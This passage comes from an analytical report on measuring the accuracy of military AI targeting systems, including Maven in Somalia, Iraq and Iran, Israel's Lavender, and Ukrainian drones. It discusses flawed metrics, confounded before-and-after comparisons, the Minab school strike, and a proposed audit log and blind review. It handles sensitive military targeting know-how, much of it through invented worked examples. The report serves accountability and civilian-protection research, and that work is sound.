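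The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain their algorithms. Scores began to recover, though Manson gave no final figure. Tanks lined up on a road are easier to find than tanks hidden in a wood, so a test on the convoy would have overstated how well the retrained software could find tanks in general.

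The choice of algorithms may also have inflated some scores. In 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. If all 1,500 would find 60 percent of tanks in the long run, and the team tested each on a sample of 100 tanks, luck alone would give the best two dozen scores of about 70 percent or more. A second test on new images would show those scores dropping back to 60 percent, but the published accounts do not mention one.

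More recent results are mostly demonstrations. In 2025 the team showed General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that its algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the algorithms recognised it only "sometimes", and that a splash of sea spray on a drone boat's single camera could make the software lose track of a ship. According to ExecutiveGov, the commander in Ivy Sting 2, an army exercise, said that AI did well on single targets and that tests with several at once would follow.

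The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the 60 percent figure from 2024. Developers have since retrained the software repeatedly, and soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) said they had worked with developers to improve an algorithm that struggled when the weather changed. The 2024 figure is therefore weak evidence about the version of Maven that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

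### The Air Force's overconfident software

A drop in accuracy is less dangerous if the software's confidence drops too, because operators can then ignore low-confidence results. In an Air Force test disclosed in 2021, the software's confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in a Defense One report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software had worked well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its confidence at 90 percent.

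A classifier usually calculates its confidence by comparing how well an image fits each category it was trained on, such as "missile" and "truck". If the image fits "missile" much better than "truck", confidence is high, even if the image looks nothing like the training pictures. For example, in training pictures taken at a slant, nine out of ten long, thin shapes may be missiles. Seen from above, trailers and pipes are long and thin too, and perhaps only a quarter of such shapes are missiles. Without labelled pictures from above, the software can't adjust for this and still gives each shape a score of 0.9.

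A change in the pictures is harder to correct for than the change of base rate discussed earlier, in which the system gave the same score in a population with fewer fighters. An operator who knows the new base rate can adjust for it. When the pictures change, the relationship between score and category changes too, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would not remove errors that all score 0.9.

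Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The armed forces may have plenty of overhead images but few from other angles, and photographs of Chinese missiles are harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians. Developers can generate artificial images to fill the gap, though these may lack details that matter in real ones. A small local test is an easier safeguard. If staff label 100 objects from the new sensor and the software gets 25 right, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to show that a figure of 90 percent is wrong.

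In the Air Force test, the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles changed together, so the results can't show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also gave no sample size. Livingstone describes the 25 percent figure as a result "in real conditions", but it came from an experiment.

### Video evidence in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides better labels for vehicles than most wars. Both armies use tanks and guns that civilians do not own, and small drones film the front almost constantly. The pilot of an attack drone normally watches through its camera until the picture cuts out. A second drone often films from above and may show an explosion, a fire or the crew running away. Later flights can show whether the vehicle has moved.

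An attack drone's video is not enough to prove a hit. Its last frames may show a tank filling the screen, but the picture goes black both on impact and when jamming or a hill blocks the signal a second earlier. Even a confirmed hit may leave a tank in working order, and several crews may hit the same abandoned vehicle. Ukraine awards its units points for strikes they can prove on video, which gives them little reason to submit anything but their successes.

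Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Such a rate depends heavily on which flights count as attempts. In the invented example below, 100 drones take off and 30 hit a vehicle.

| Flights counted as attempts | Number | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drones launched | 100 | 30 | 30% |
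| Drones that reached the area and whose pilots saw a target | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| Drones whose software locked on to the target | 36 | 30 | 83% |

If 12 of the 30 hits put a vehicle out of action, the success rate per launch is only 12 percent, but a manufacturer could advertise 83 percent without making up any hits.

In this example, the software locks on to 45 percent of targets, which is in line with one manufacturer's experience. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Even that figure could overestimate recall, since it leaves out tanks hidden so well that neither the pilot nor the software notices them.

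A high hit rate may also have little to do with recognition. In many attacks the pilot selects the target and the software only steers towards it after jamming cuts the link. It can do this by following a patch of pixels, whether the patch shows a tank, a wreck or a bush. The guidance still succeeds if it hits a wreck that the pilot mistook for a working tank.

Comparisons of AI-guided drones with manually flown ones have another weakness, because crews choose when to use each kind. If they save the more expensive AI-guided drones for vehicles in the open, those drones will hit more often for that reason alone. A fair trial would assign the two kinds at random to similar targets, count every launch and have people outside the unit judge the video.

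### From a correct label to a lawful target

A working Russian tank at the front is almost always a lawful target, so identifying it correctly is nearly enough to decide whether Ukraine may attack it. This is true of few other objects, because under Additional Protocol I an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

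An image of a truck may not show what is inside, as with the crates in Airwars' story. If software correctly labels all 100 trucks on a road and 30 of them are carrying military supplies, its precision is 100 percent for trucks and 30 percent for military objectives. Identifying a truck also does not establish whether its driver is a civilian.

A building's use can change without its appearance changing. The school struck at Minab had been inside an Iranian naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites. Software that labelled it "building" would have been right before and after the wall went up. Sources told CNN that the American coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A better detector might have detected the new wall, but someone would still have had to find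 out what was behind it and update the intelligence.

At sea, planners may try to avoid the problem by defining an area. In the argument Manson described to Bateman, everything left there after commercial ships have had time to leave is presumably hostile, so the software need only detect that something is there. A missile that misses would also do less harm than in a city, because it is likely to hit water. But the argument depends on the civilians having left. If 40 warships and ten fishing boats remain, one in five of the targets found by a perfect ship detector will be a fishing boat.

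### Speed and staffing

Two of the most impressive figures for Maven measure staffing and speed, and neither comes with a count of wrong targets. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven's software matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Army Times reports that the time to pass a target digitally fell from 743 minutes in the first exercise to under one minute.

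Reported target numbers need similar care. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. *Point, click, destroy* describes the 5,000 as targets that America can "identify and hit" in a day. American forces hit about 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, so the higher figure appears to describe capacity more than practice.

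Speed can make a strike more accurate when the target moves. A tank may have left the position where it was seen 12 hours ago, and passing on its location within a minute reduces the risk of striking an empty field. Faster detection can also protect bystanders. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. But the testers already knew that the shepherd was there, and one clip cannot show how often the software misses people or reports people who are not there.

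Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. According to Kraus, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Acceptances given that quickly would be poor labels for an accuracy test.

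## Do strike results show whether AI made targeting more accurate?

Strike results might show indirectly whether AI made targeting more accurate, even if nobody can establish how many of a program's targets were correct. An army that misidentifies fewer people should kill fewer civilians, other things being equal. Counting dead civilians is hard, but it does not require settling the status of every man on a target list. A fall in the number of small children killed per strike would be informative even if the two sides disputed who the dead men were.

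The Israeli military has claimed that its AI tools reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, calls its technology critical to protecting civilians in war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

The strongest case that AI made targeting more accurate is about individual strikes. Software can combine reports held in separate databases, detect that a building has changed, and pass on a target's position before he moves. Any of these could prevent a mistake. A supporter can accept that AI also increases total deaths by letting an army attack more often, and still argue that each strike is less likely to hit the wrong person or building than it would have been without the software.

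### The comparison the claim needs

Civilian deaths depend on more than correct identification. If every strike kills its target, and p and k again stand for the precision of the target list and the bystanders killed per strike, then

civilian deaths per strike = (1 − p) + k.

A count of dead civilians does not show the size of each part. Suppose new software raises precision from 80 to 90 percent, while commanders start to accept more risk to bystanders and k rises from 0.5 to 1. Civilian deaths rise from 0.7 to 1.1 per strike, although targeting has become more accurate. If precision instead fell from 90 to 80 percent while smaller bombs cut k from 1 to 0.5, deaths would fall from 1.1 to 0.7, and the software would get credit for a reduction that the smaller bombs caused.

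A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without AI, under the same rules and with similar weapons and a similar mix of targets.

| Place | Strikes without AI | Of which harmed civilians | Strikes with AI | Of which harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 100 | 5 (5%) | 150 | 12 (8%) |
| Towns | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Total | 200 | 45 (22.5%) | 200 | 36 (18%) |

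The strikes with AI harmed civilians less often overall than the strikes without it, but more often in both open country and towns when each is counted separately. Their overall rate was lower only because planners used the software mostly in open country, where strikes harmed civilians less often.

Investigators also have to count harm the same way for strikes made with and without AI. If they visit the sites of AI-assisted strikes but judge the others from video, they will find more deaths from the AI-assisted strikes even if both kinds were equally harmful. The best comparison would come from giving the software to some units a few months before others, in random order, and keeping the rules for strikes the same in the meantime.

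The Israeli military does not appear to have published any such comparison. It would struggle to make one from its own records, because it rarely counted the civilians its strikes killed. Officers who described Lavender said the army also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in the same weeks it adopted the program's lists. A rise in deaths per strike in Gaza would therefore not refute the army's claim, but the army has not produced results that support it.

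### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and The Intercept attempted a before-and-after comparison in November 2026. Katrina Manson reports in her book that Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used that date to divide Airwars' records of alleged American strikes into the two years before and the two years after. The first two rows and the last row of the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the third follows from them.

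| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths.

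The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The rounded fractions imply that about nine of 64 strikes (14 percent) harmed civilians before Maven, and at least 31 of 153 (20 percent) did afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 11 points.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and this is a fair assessment of the advocates' claim. The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi accepts that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

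Strike results are hard to attribute to AI partly because the United States loosened its rules in 2017, months before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed those requirements and let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles. The looser rules alone could explain the whole increase in harm.

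The number of strikes also seems to have been rising before Maven arrived. The War Horse cites Airwars data showing 19 American strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definition, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the earlier period were outside 2016, presumably almost all in 2017. The "before" period therefore includes months under the looser rules. It also includes an earlier change in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect African troops as well as American ones.

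An anonymous drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 blamed poor supervision, describing "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes" in an account carried by the Mail & Guardian. In a strike near El Burr that April, an American team killed a woman and child after mistaking them for a man, The Intercept (2023) found. Maven had been in the country for about four months, but no public record shows whether the team used it. A before-and-after comparison would count these deaths as occurring after Maven's arrival, whether the cause was the software, the rules or careless vetting.

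The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and the software's arrival in a country does not prove anyone used it. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected an early version, according to Kraus. If Maven assisted 40 of the 153 strikes and halved the civilian deaths in those 40, and the strikes were otherwise alike, average civilian deaths per strike would fall by only 13 percent. That drop would be hard to notice beside the effect of a large change in the rules.

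A better comparison would use a country where American rules loosened at the same time but the military did not introduce Maven. Iraq and Syria do not qualify, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia. A before-and-after count in those countries could also mislead in the opposite direction, by making Maven appear to have reduced civilian deaths. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended earlier in 2017, so civilian deaths would probably have fallen in 2018 even without Maven.

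Deaths per strike may also be too narrow a measure. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, and Shabibi considers the rise in strikes consistent with that. If the software caused some of the additional strikes, an account of its effects should include the people killed in them, even if each strike was no less accurate than before. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues more broadly that AI helps to widen the range of people and places that armies attack. The Somali figures fit that argument but can't confirm it, because looser rules would also have produced more strikes.

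### "No way of knowing"

Studying single strikes avoids some of these problems if someone recorded how planners chose the target. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. It was the first such public statement about individual American strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

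One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away, and the blast killed him. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence dated January 2025, which did not explain the circumstances.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

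Both statements could be true if nobody recorded when planners used AI. But the first would then mean very little, because an investigator would find no indication of AI in a file that didn't mention it, whether or not software proposed the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says that those assessments did not cover the technology behind the choice of target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

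Al-Rawi was a bystander, so he could have died in a strike on a correctly identified target. Even proof that Maven had found the car would therefore not show that the software made a mistake. The same night's attacks reportedly also killed up to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed units partly integrated into the Iraqi state. A comparison based on civilian deaths might leave them out, because an armed force's own medics are not civilians, though the law protects them from attack.

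Because there is no record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the results of strikes with and without it. Guessing would obscure real differences. Suppose there are equal numbers of strikes with and without AI, and that 10 percent of those with it and 20 percent of those without it harm civilians. If analysts put 30 percent of each kind in the wrong group, the measured rates would be 13 and 17 percent, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 4.

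More is known about Maven's part in an October 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Shabibi reports that the military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

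The detection was correct, because the vehicle was there. But if Barakat's account is true, the men were attacked because the software found civilians whom people had overlooked. Finding more vehicles protects civilians only if someone also establishes who is in them.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at at least 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities first reported 168 dead, then lowered the figure to 156 in April after investigations that included DNA tests. The death toll is now unusually well established, but it does not show how the school became a target.

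The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. According to Just Security, the school was once part of a naval base but had since lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and walls decorated in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly took coordinates from that record without checking it against current images.

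The mistake could have been corrected before the strike. An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the people planning the strike never saw the note because their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, which would mean that this part of the software worked and people overrode it.

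In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. The New York Times (2026) reported that officials were examining that question, and that the language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than AI, as did the sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who thought "human error in wartime" more likely, but it also describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

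Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role. It cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a person can approve a target that software recommends.

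"Human error" and "overreliance on AI" may describe the same mistake. Someone failed to update a record, the software may have turned that record into a recommendation, and the people who approved the strike did not check it. Several news organisations and a preliminary American assessment provide strong evidence that the record was outdated. The evidence that Maven recommended the site is weaker because it depends on Bloomberg's account of an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

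It is also unclear whether planners without AI would have spared the school. Semafor points out that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. In 1999, long before Maven existed, American officials blamed outdated maps for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But the Bloomberg findings suggest that the AI system was doing work that used to take analysts hours, and an analyst might have noticed the school's entrances or its website.

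Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the US battle damage assessment indicated that American forces had hit the school, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Cohen's sources said leaders then held off on ordering the third stage, a standard intelligence review that would help determine what had happened. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The military had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base.

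By late October the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry. A UN mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Under the law of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether a person or a program proposed it.

### A perfect score and a wrong record

The mistake at Minab was in the record of what the building was used for, so image recognition and missile guidance could both have worked perfectly. A test that used the same record as its reference standard would have missed the mistake, because a recommendation to strike the building as a naval target would have matched the record and counted as correct.

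The number of such mistakes grows as records age. Suppose a database lists 1,000 buildings, all of them military, and each year 1 percent of those still in military use pass to civilians. If nobody updates the records for ten years, the share that are wrong will be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A program could recognise all 1,000 buildings, for a recognition score of 100 percent, and still present about 96 civilian buildings as military ones.

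AI might help find these outdated records, for example by comparing old and new images and flagging a new wall. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI if people follow up on what it flags.

The strikes on Iran offer almost no way to measure what AI contributed. Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and the few left for comparison may have been unusual in other ways. Nobody has checked the rest of the strikes for mistakes, so the one notorious mistake doesn't give an error rate. Earlier wars make a poor baseline because the enemy and the weapons were different and the bombing was slower. Airwars found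 that far more sites were hit in the first days of the Iran war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

Comparing strikes before and after Central Command's new checks would have the same problem as the Somalia comparison. The command changed its procedures and its use of AI at the same time, so a fall in civilian deaths could be due to either.

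## What records would allow an accuracy claim to be checked?

Nobody outside the armies that used AI in Gaza, Somalia and Iran has the records needed to measure how often the software proposed the wrong target, and the armies may not have them either. An army could collect those records while it fights by running an audit alongside the software.

### Before the first recommendation

The army would start by writing down what counts as a correct target. For a program that looks for fighters, a correct target might be someone with a continuous combat function in a named armed group on the day of the strike. The definition should specify whether police officers, smugglers and former members count, because the ICRC and American tests treat them differently. If the army's lawyers disagree, reviewers can label every case under both tests and the army can publish two figures.

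A definition chosen after the results are in can change a total without anyone falsifying a record, as the F-117 wing's looser wartime definition of a hit did. Exclusions can also change a total. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the count left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A reader who didn't know that could mistake 153 for the toll of all American strikes.

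Each time the program recommends a target, the system should save an entry that nobody can edit afterwards.

| What the log records | What an auditor can then check |
|---|---|
| A copy of the evidence as it stood | Whether a record was out of date or a phone had changed hands |
| Score and threshold | Whether officers lowered the threshold to get more targets |
| Software version | Whether an earlier test applies to the program in use |
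| What the officer saw, for how long, and the decision | Whether anyone really reviewed the recommendation |
| A code for each human source | Whether two supporting reports came from one informant |

The log needs a saved copy of the data planners used, because a link to a live database would show the auditor corrections that staff made after the strike. It also needs an entry for strikes that planners chose without software. Otherwise a blank field could mean either that nobody used AI or that nobody recorded its use, as in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

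Analysts also need to agree on words for certainty, since "probable" may mean 55 percent to one and 90 percent to another. In its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, the Pentagon told the Joint Staff to standardise such terms. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent, a conclusion the Joint Staff asked to have deleted.

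### Choosing and judging the cases

The auditors then draw random samples of the recommendations that officers accepted, the ones they rejected, and the people the program never flagged. Comparing the accepted and rejected samples shows how much human review improves accuracy. If the share of fighters is the same in both, the review shortened the list without making it more accurate.

A simple random sample of unflagged people would contain too few fighters to be useful. Auditors can do better by sampling heavily from people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose that in the invented territory of a million people, this group has 24,500 residents, including 2,000 of the 3,000 fighters the classifier missed. A sample of 500 from the group would include about 41 fighters, each representing 49 people, which is enough for a fair estimate. Another 500 from the remaining 900,000 unflagged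 residents would probably include one fighter or none, and each one found would add 1,800 to the estimate of missed fighters. Estimated recall would be about 93 percent if the second sample included no fighters and 88 percent if it included one. Investigating 1,000 people whom nobody suspects is intrusive, so the auditors should rely as far as possible on files the army already holds.

People who took no part in the targeting should judge the cases without seeing the score, the program's classification or the officer's decision. If only flagged people have thick files, reviewers will soon work out who was flagged, even with the scores deleted. Clerks should therefore assemble every file from the same kinds of raw material and mix the groups together. Two reviewers should judge each case separately, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer, and should use evidence that was never given to the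 program wherever they can. Adding some cases with known answers lets the auditors estimate the reviewers' error rates and correct for them.

The US Army had begun training "red teams," which challenge a plan from the outside. Under the 2022 plan, these teams were to help prevent mistaken identifications. A revived training school held its first course in 2023, but the Army later stopped funding the instructors, according to the DoD Inspector General.

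After a strike, the auditors should record separately whether the target was a fighter, whether he was present and what harm civilians suffered, and mark each as established or unknown. They might learn in March that a man was a fighter who had left the house before the bomb fell, and only in October that the bomb killed his neighbours. Drone video in Ukraine can show what happened to a vehicle the same day, but establishing a person's status may take years. The auditors should also follow people who were flagged but never attacked, because people are often easier to identify while they are alive.

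Each file should record what the commander knew before the strike separately from what investigators learned later. The legality of a decision depends on the information available at the time, so a strike on the wrong man can still have been lawful. Officers may report mistakes more honestly if the audit preserves that difference.

### Sixty unresolved cases

Suppose the auditors examine 200 flagged people chosen at random. They confirm that 120 were correct targets and 20 were not, but cannot resolve the other 60. Precision is between 60 percent (120/200) and 90 percent (180/200). An army that drops the unresolved cases would report 120/140, or 86 percent, which is accurate only if about 51 of the 60 were correct targets.

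The scores give a reason to doubt that.

| Score | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved | Possible precision | Without unresolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80–95% | 94% |
| 70–89 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40–85% | 73% |
| All | 120 | 20 | 60 | 60–90% | 86% |

Most of the unresolved cases had lower scores, and the program was wrong more often at lower scores. If the unresolved cases in each row were correct as often as the resolved ones, overall precision would be 83 percent. Even that may be too high, because a person who left little evidence for the auditors probably left little for the program too.

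The auditors can narrow the range by choosing 20 of the 60 at random and investigating them much more thoroughly. The method fails if they pick the 20 easiest cases instead. Survey researchers similarly visit a sample of the people who ignored a questionnaire. Suppose the auditors confirm ten of the 20, refute six and cannot resolve four. If the 20 are representative, 50 to 70 percent of the 60 were correct targets, or 30 to 42 people, which puts precision between 75 and 81 percent. Allowing for sampling error widens this to roughly 70 to 86 percent, which is still much narrower than the original range.

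The auditors should also record why they could not resolve a case, because the reason affects whether it can be resolved later. They can go back to a village they could not reach during the war, but they may never be able to resolve a case in which two informants contradicted each other and have both since died.

### What investigators can recover after a war

The end of the fighting gives investigators access to places, archives and people, though each kind of evidence answers only part of the question.

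| Evidence | What it can establish | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters and pay records | Membership and role on a given date | Whether the person had since left or changed jobs |
| Graves and remains | Identity, age, number of dead, sometimes cause of death | Whether the person was a fighter |
| Hospital records | Who arrived injured, when, and with what wounds | Where they were hit, and who died at the scene |
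| Site visits | How people used the building, and which weapon hit it | Who was staying there that night |
| Interviews with detainees | Units, roles and who used which phone | Whether the detainee is protecting someone or seeking a deal |

These sources are most useful together. A pay record may list a man as a driver, a detained former comrade may say that he drove rockets to launch sites, and a hospital record may show that he died on the night of the strike. The comrade's account is more credible if it includes details the interrogator did not give him. A detainee can safely call a dead man a fighter to protect a living one, and statements made under torture are worthless as labels.

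Armies can return to old cases, as Africa Command did with the 2018 strike near El Burr. By November 2024 it was working on procedures for investigating reports about events more than five years old, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). At a workshop that month, Central Command presented its first interview with a person harmed by American operations under the Pentagon's new civilian-harm programme. The center, which trains and advises the commands, had helped Central Command assess whether that person was a civilian.

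Some facts can't be recovered. A man who joined one ambush and told nobody may have left no trace. If everyone in a house died and the neighbours had already fled, nobody may be able to say whether the target was inside. Documents won't show whether a member had privately decided to quit. Evidence also survives unevenly, since a defeated group may burn its archive while the victor keeps the files that suit it. The auditors may therefore resolve many cases in one district and almost none in the next, so they should report a separate range for each district.

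### Tests before and during use

Armies should find out whether their software works before a war ends. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Testers can prove little about such systems by formal methods and depend on simulations and trials, which provide only partial evidence. Data from one war may also be a poor test of how a system will perform in another.

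In its briefing, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have safeguards such as reliable, explainable and traceable systems under meaningful human control. It also asks states to develop common practices for testing, auditing, reporting and reviews after an attack, and opposes experimenting on real people in place of testing beforehand. But a test range has no real armed group whose members the software could try to identify. An army could instead run the program on live intelligence without showing anyone its recommendations, then score them as the true answers emerge. This would produce no targets, but it would still require surveillance.

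Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want military AI to meet the standards applied to older dangerous technologies. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its intended use, rather than testing vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a language model's score on puzzles is no evidence that it can select targets. The developer should present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific job in a defined setting.

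The standard for what counts as safe enough has to be set first, and Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions, not developers, to set it. Their example is a scale that engineers use to grade protective functions such as an emergency shut-off. The lowest grade allows the function to fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01 percent. A target list with 10 percent errors would be at the bottom of that scale, though the comparison is loose because the scale grades protective functions, not lists of people.

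They reject average human performance as a safety threshold because software fails in different and less predictable ways. The warning is reasonable, since software that is wrong half the time isn't acceptable just because analysts are wrong as often. But if analysts would otherwise choose the targets, it matters to people living in the targeted area whether the software makes more mistakes than the analysts do. Auditors could compare the two by putting the analysts' nominations through the same blind review.

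Armies have often done without such evidence. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few models of battles or campaigns, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. It recommends testing software under varied conditions and telling users where it performs badly. States have not agreed on an international forum for setting such rules. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: adding decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting separate talks, or taking no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether separate talks are needed.

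### What remains at the Pentagon

The United States already has rules that cover part of this work. A 2023 Pentagon instruction sets procedures for assessing civilian harm, and federal law requires a policy on civilian casualties and a center to support it. In 2024 the Joint Staff updated its targeting manual, JP 3-60, to include lessons about civilian harm.

The Pentagon has since lost most of the people and tools for applying them. The Department of War reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) quotes officials who said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

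A planned database would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The Army had finished three of five preliminary versions and expected to start using it in October 2025, but then stopped funding it. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 2022 plan's 11 objectives and might not be complying with its own policy. He recommended a plan for meeting the legal requirements, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed.

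Commanders had warned against the cuts. In a memo quoted in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Central Command predicted "an increased risk of target misidentification". The command said it needed at least nine of its 16 civilian-harm staff, but it had one when the war with Iran began. In April 2026 a senior official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts across the military, which had just under 200 before the cuts. Commanders supported the idea, but it was still a proposal in August.

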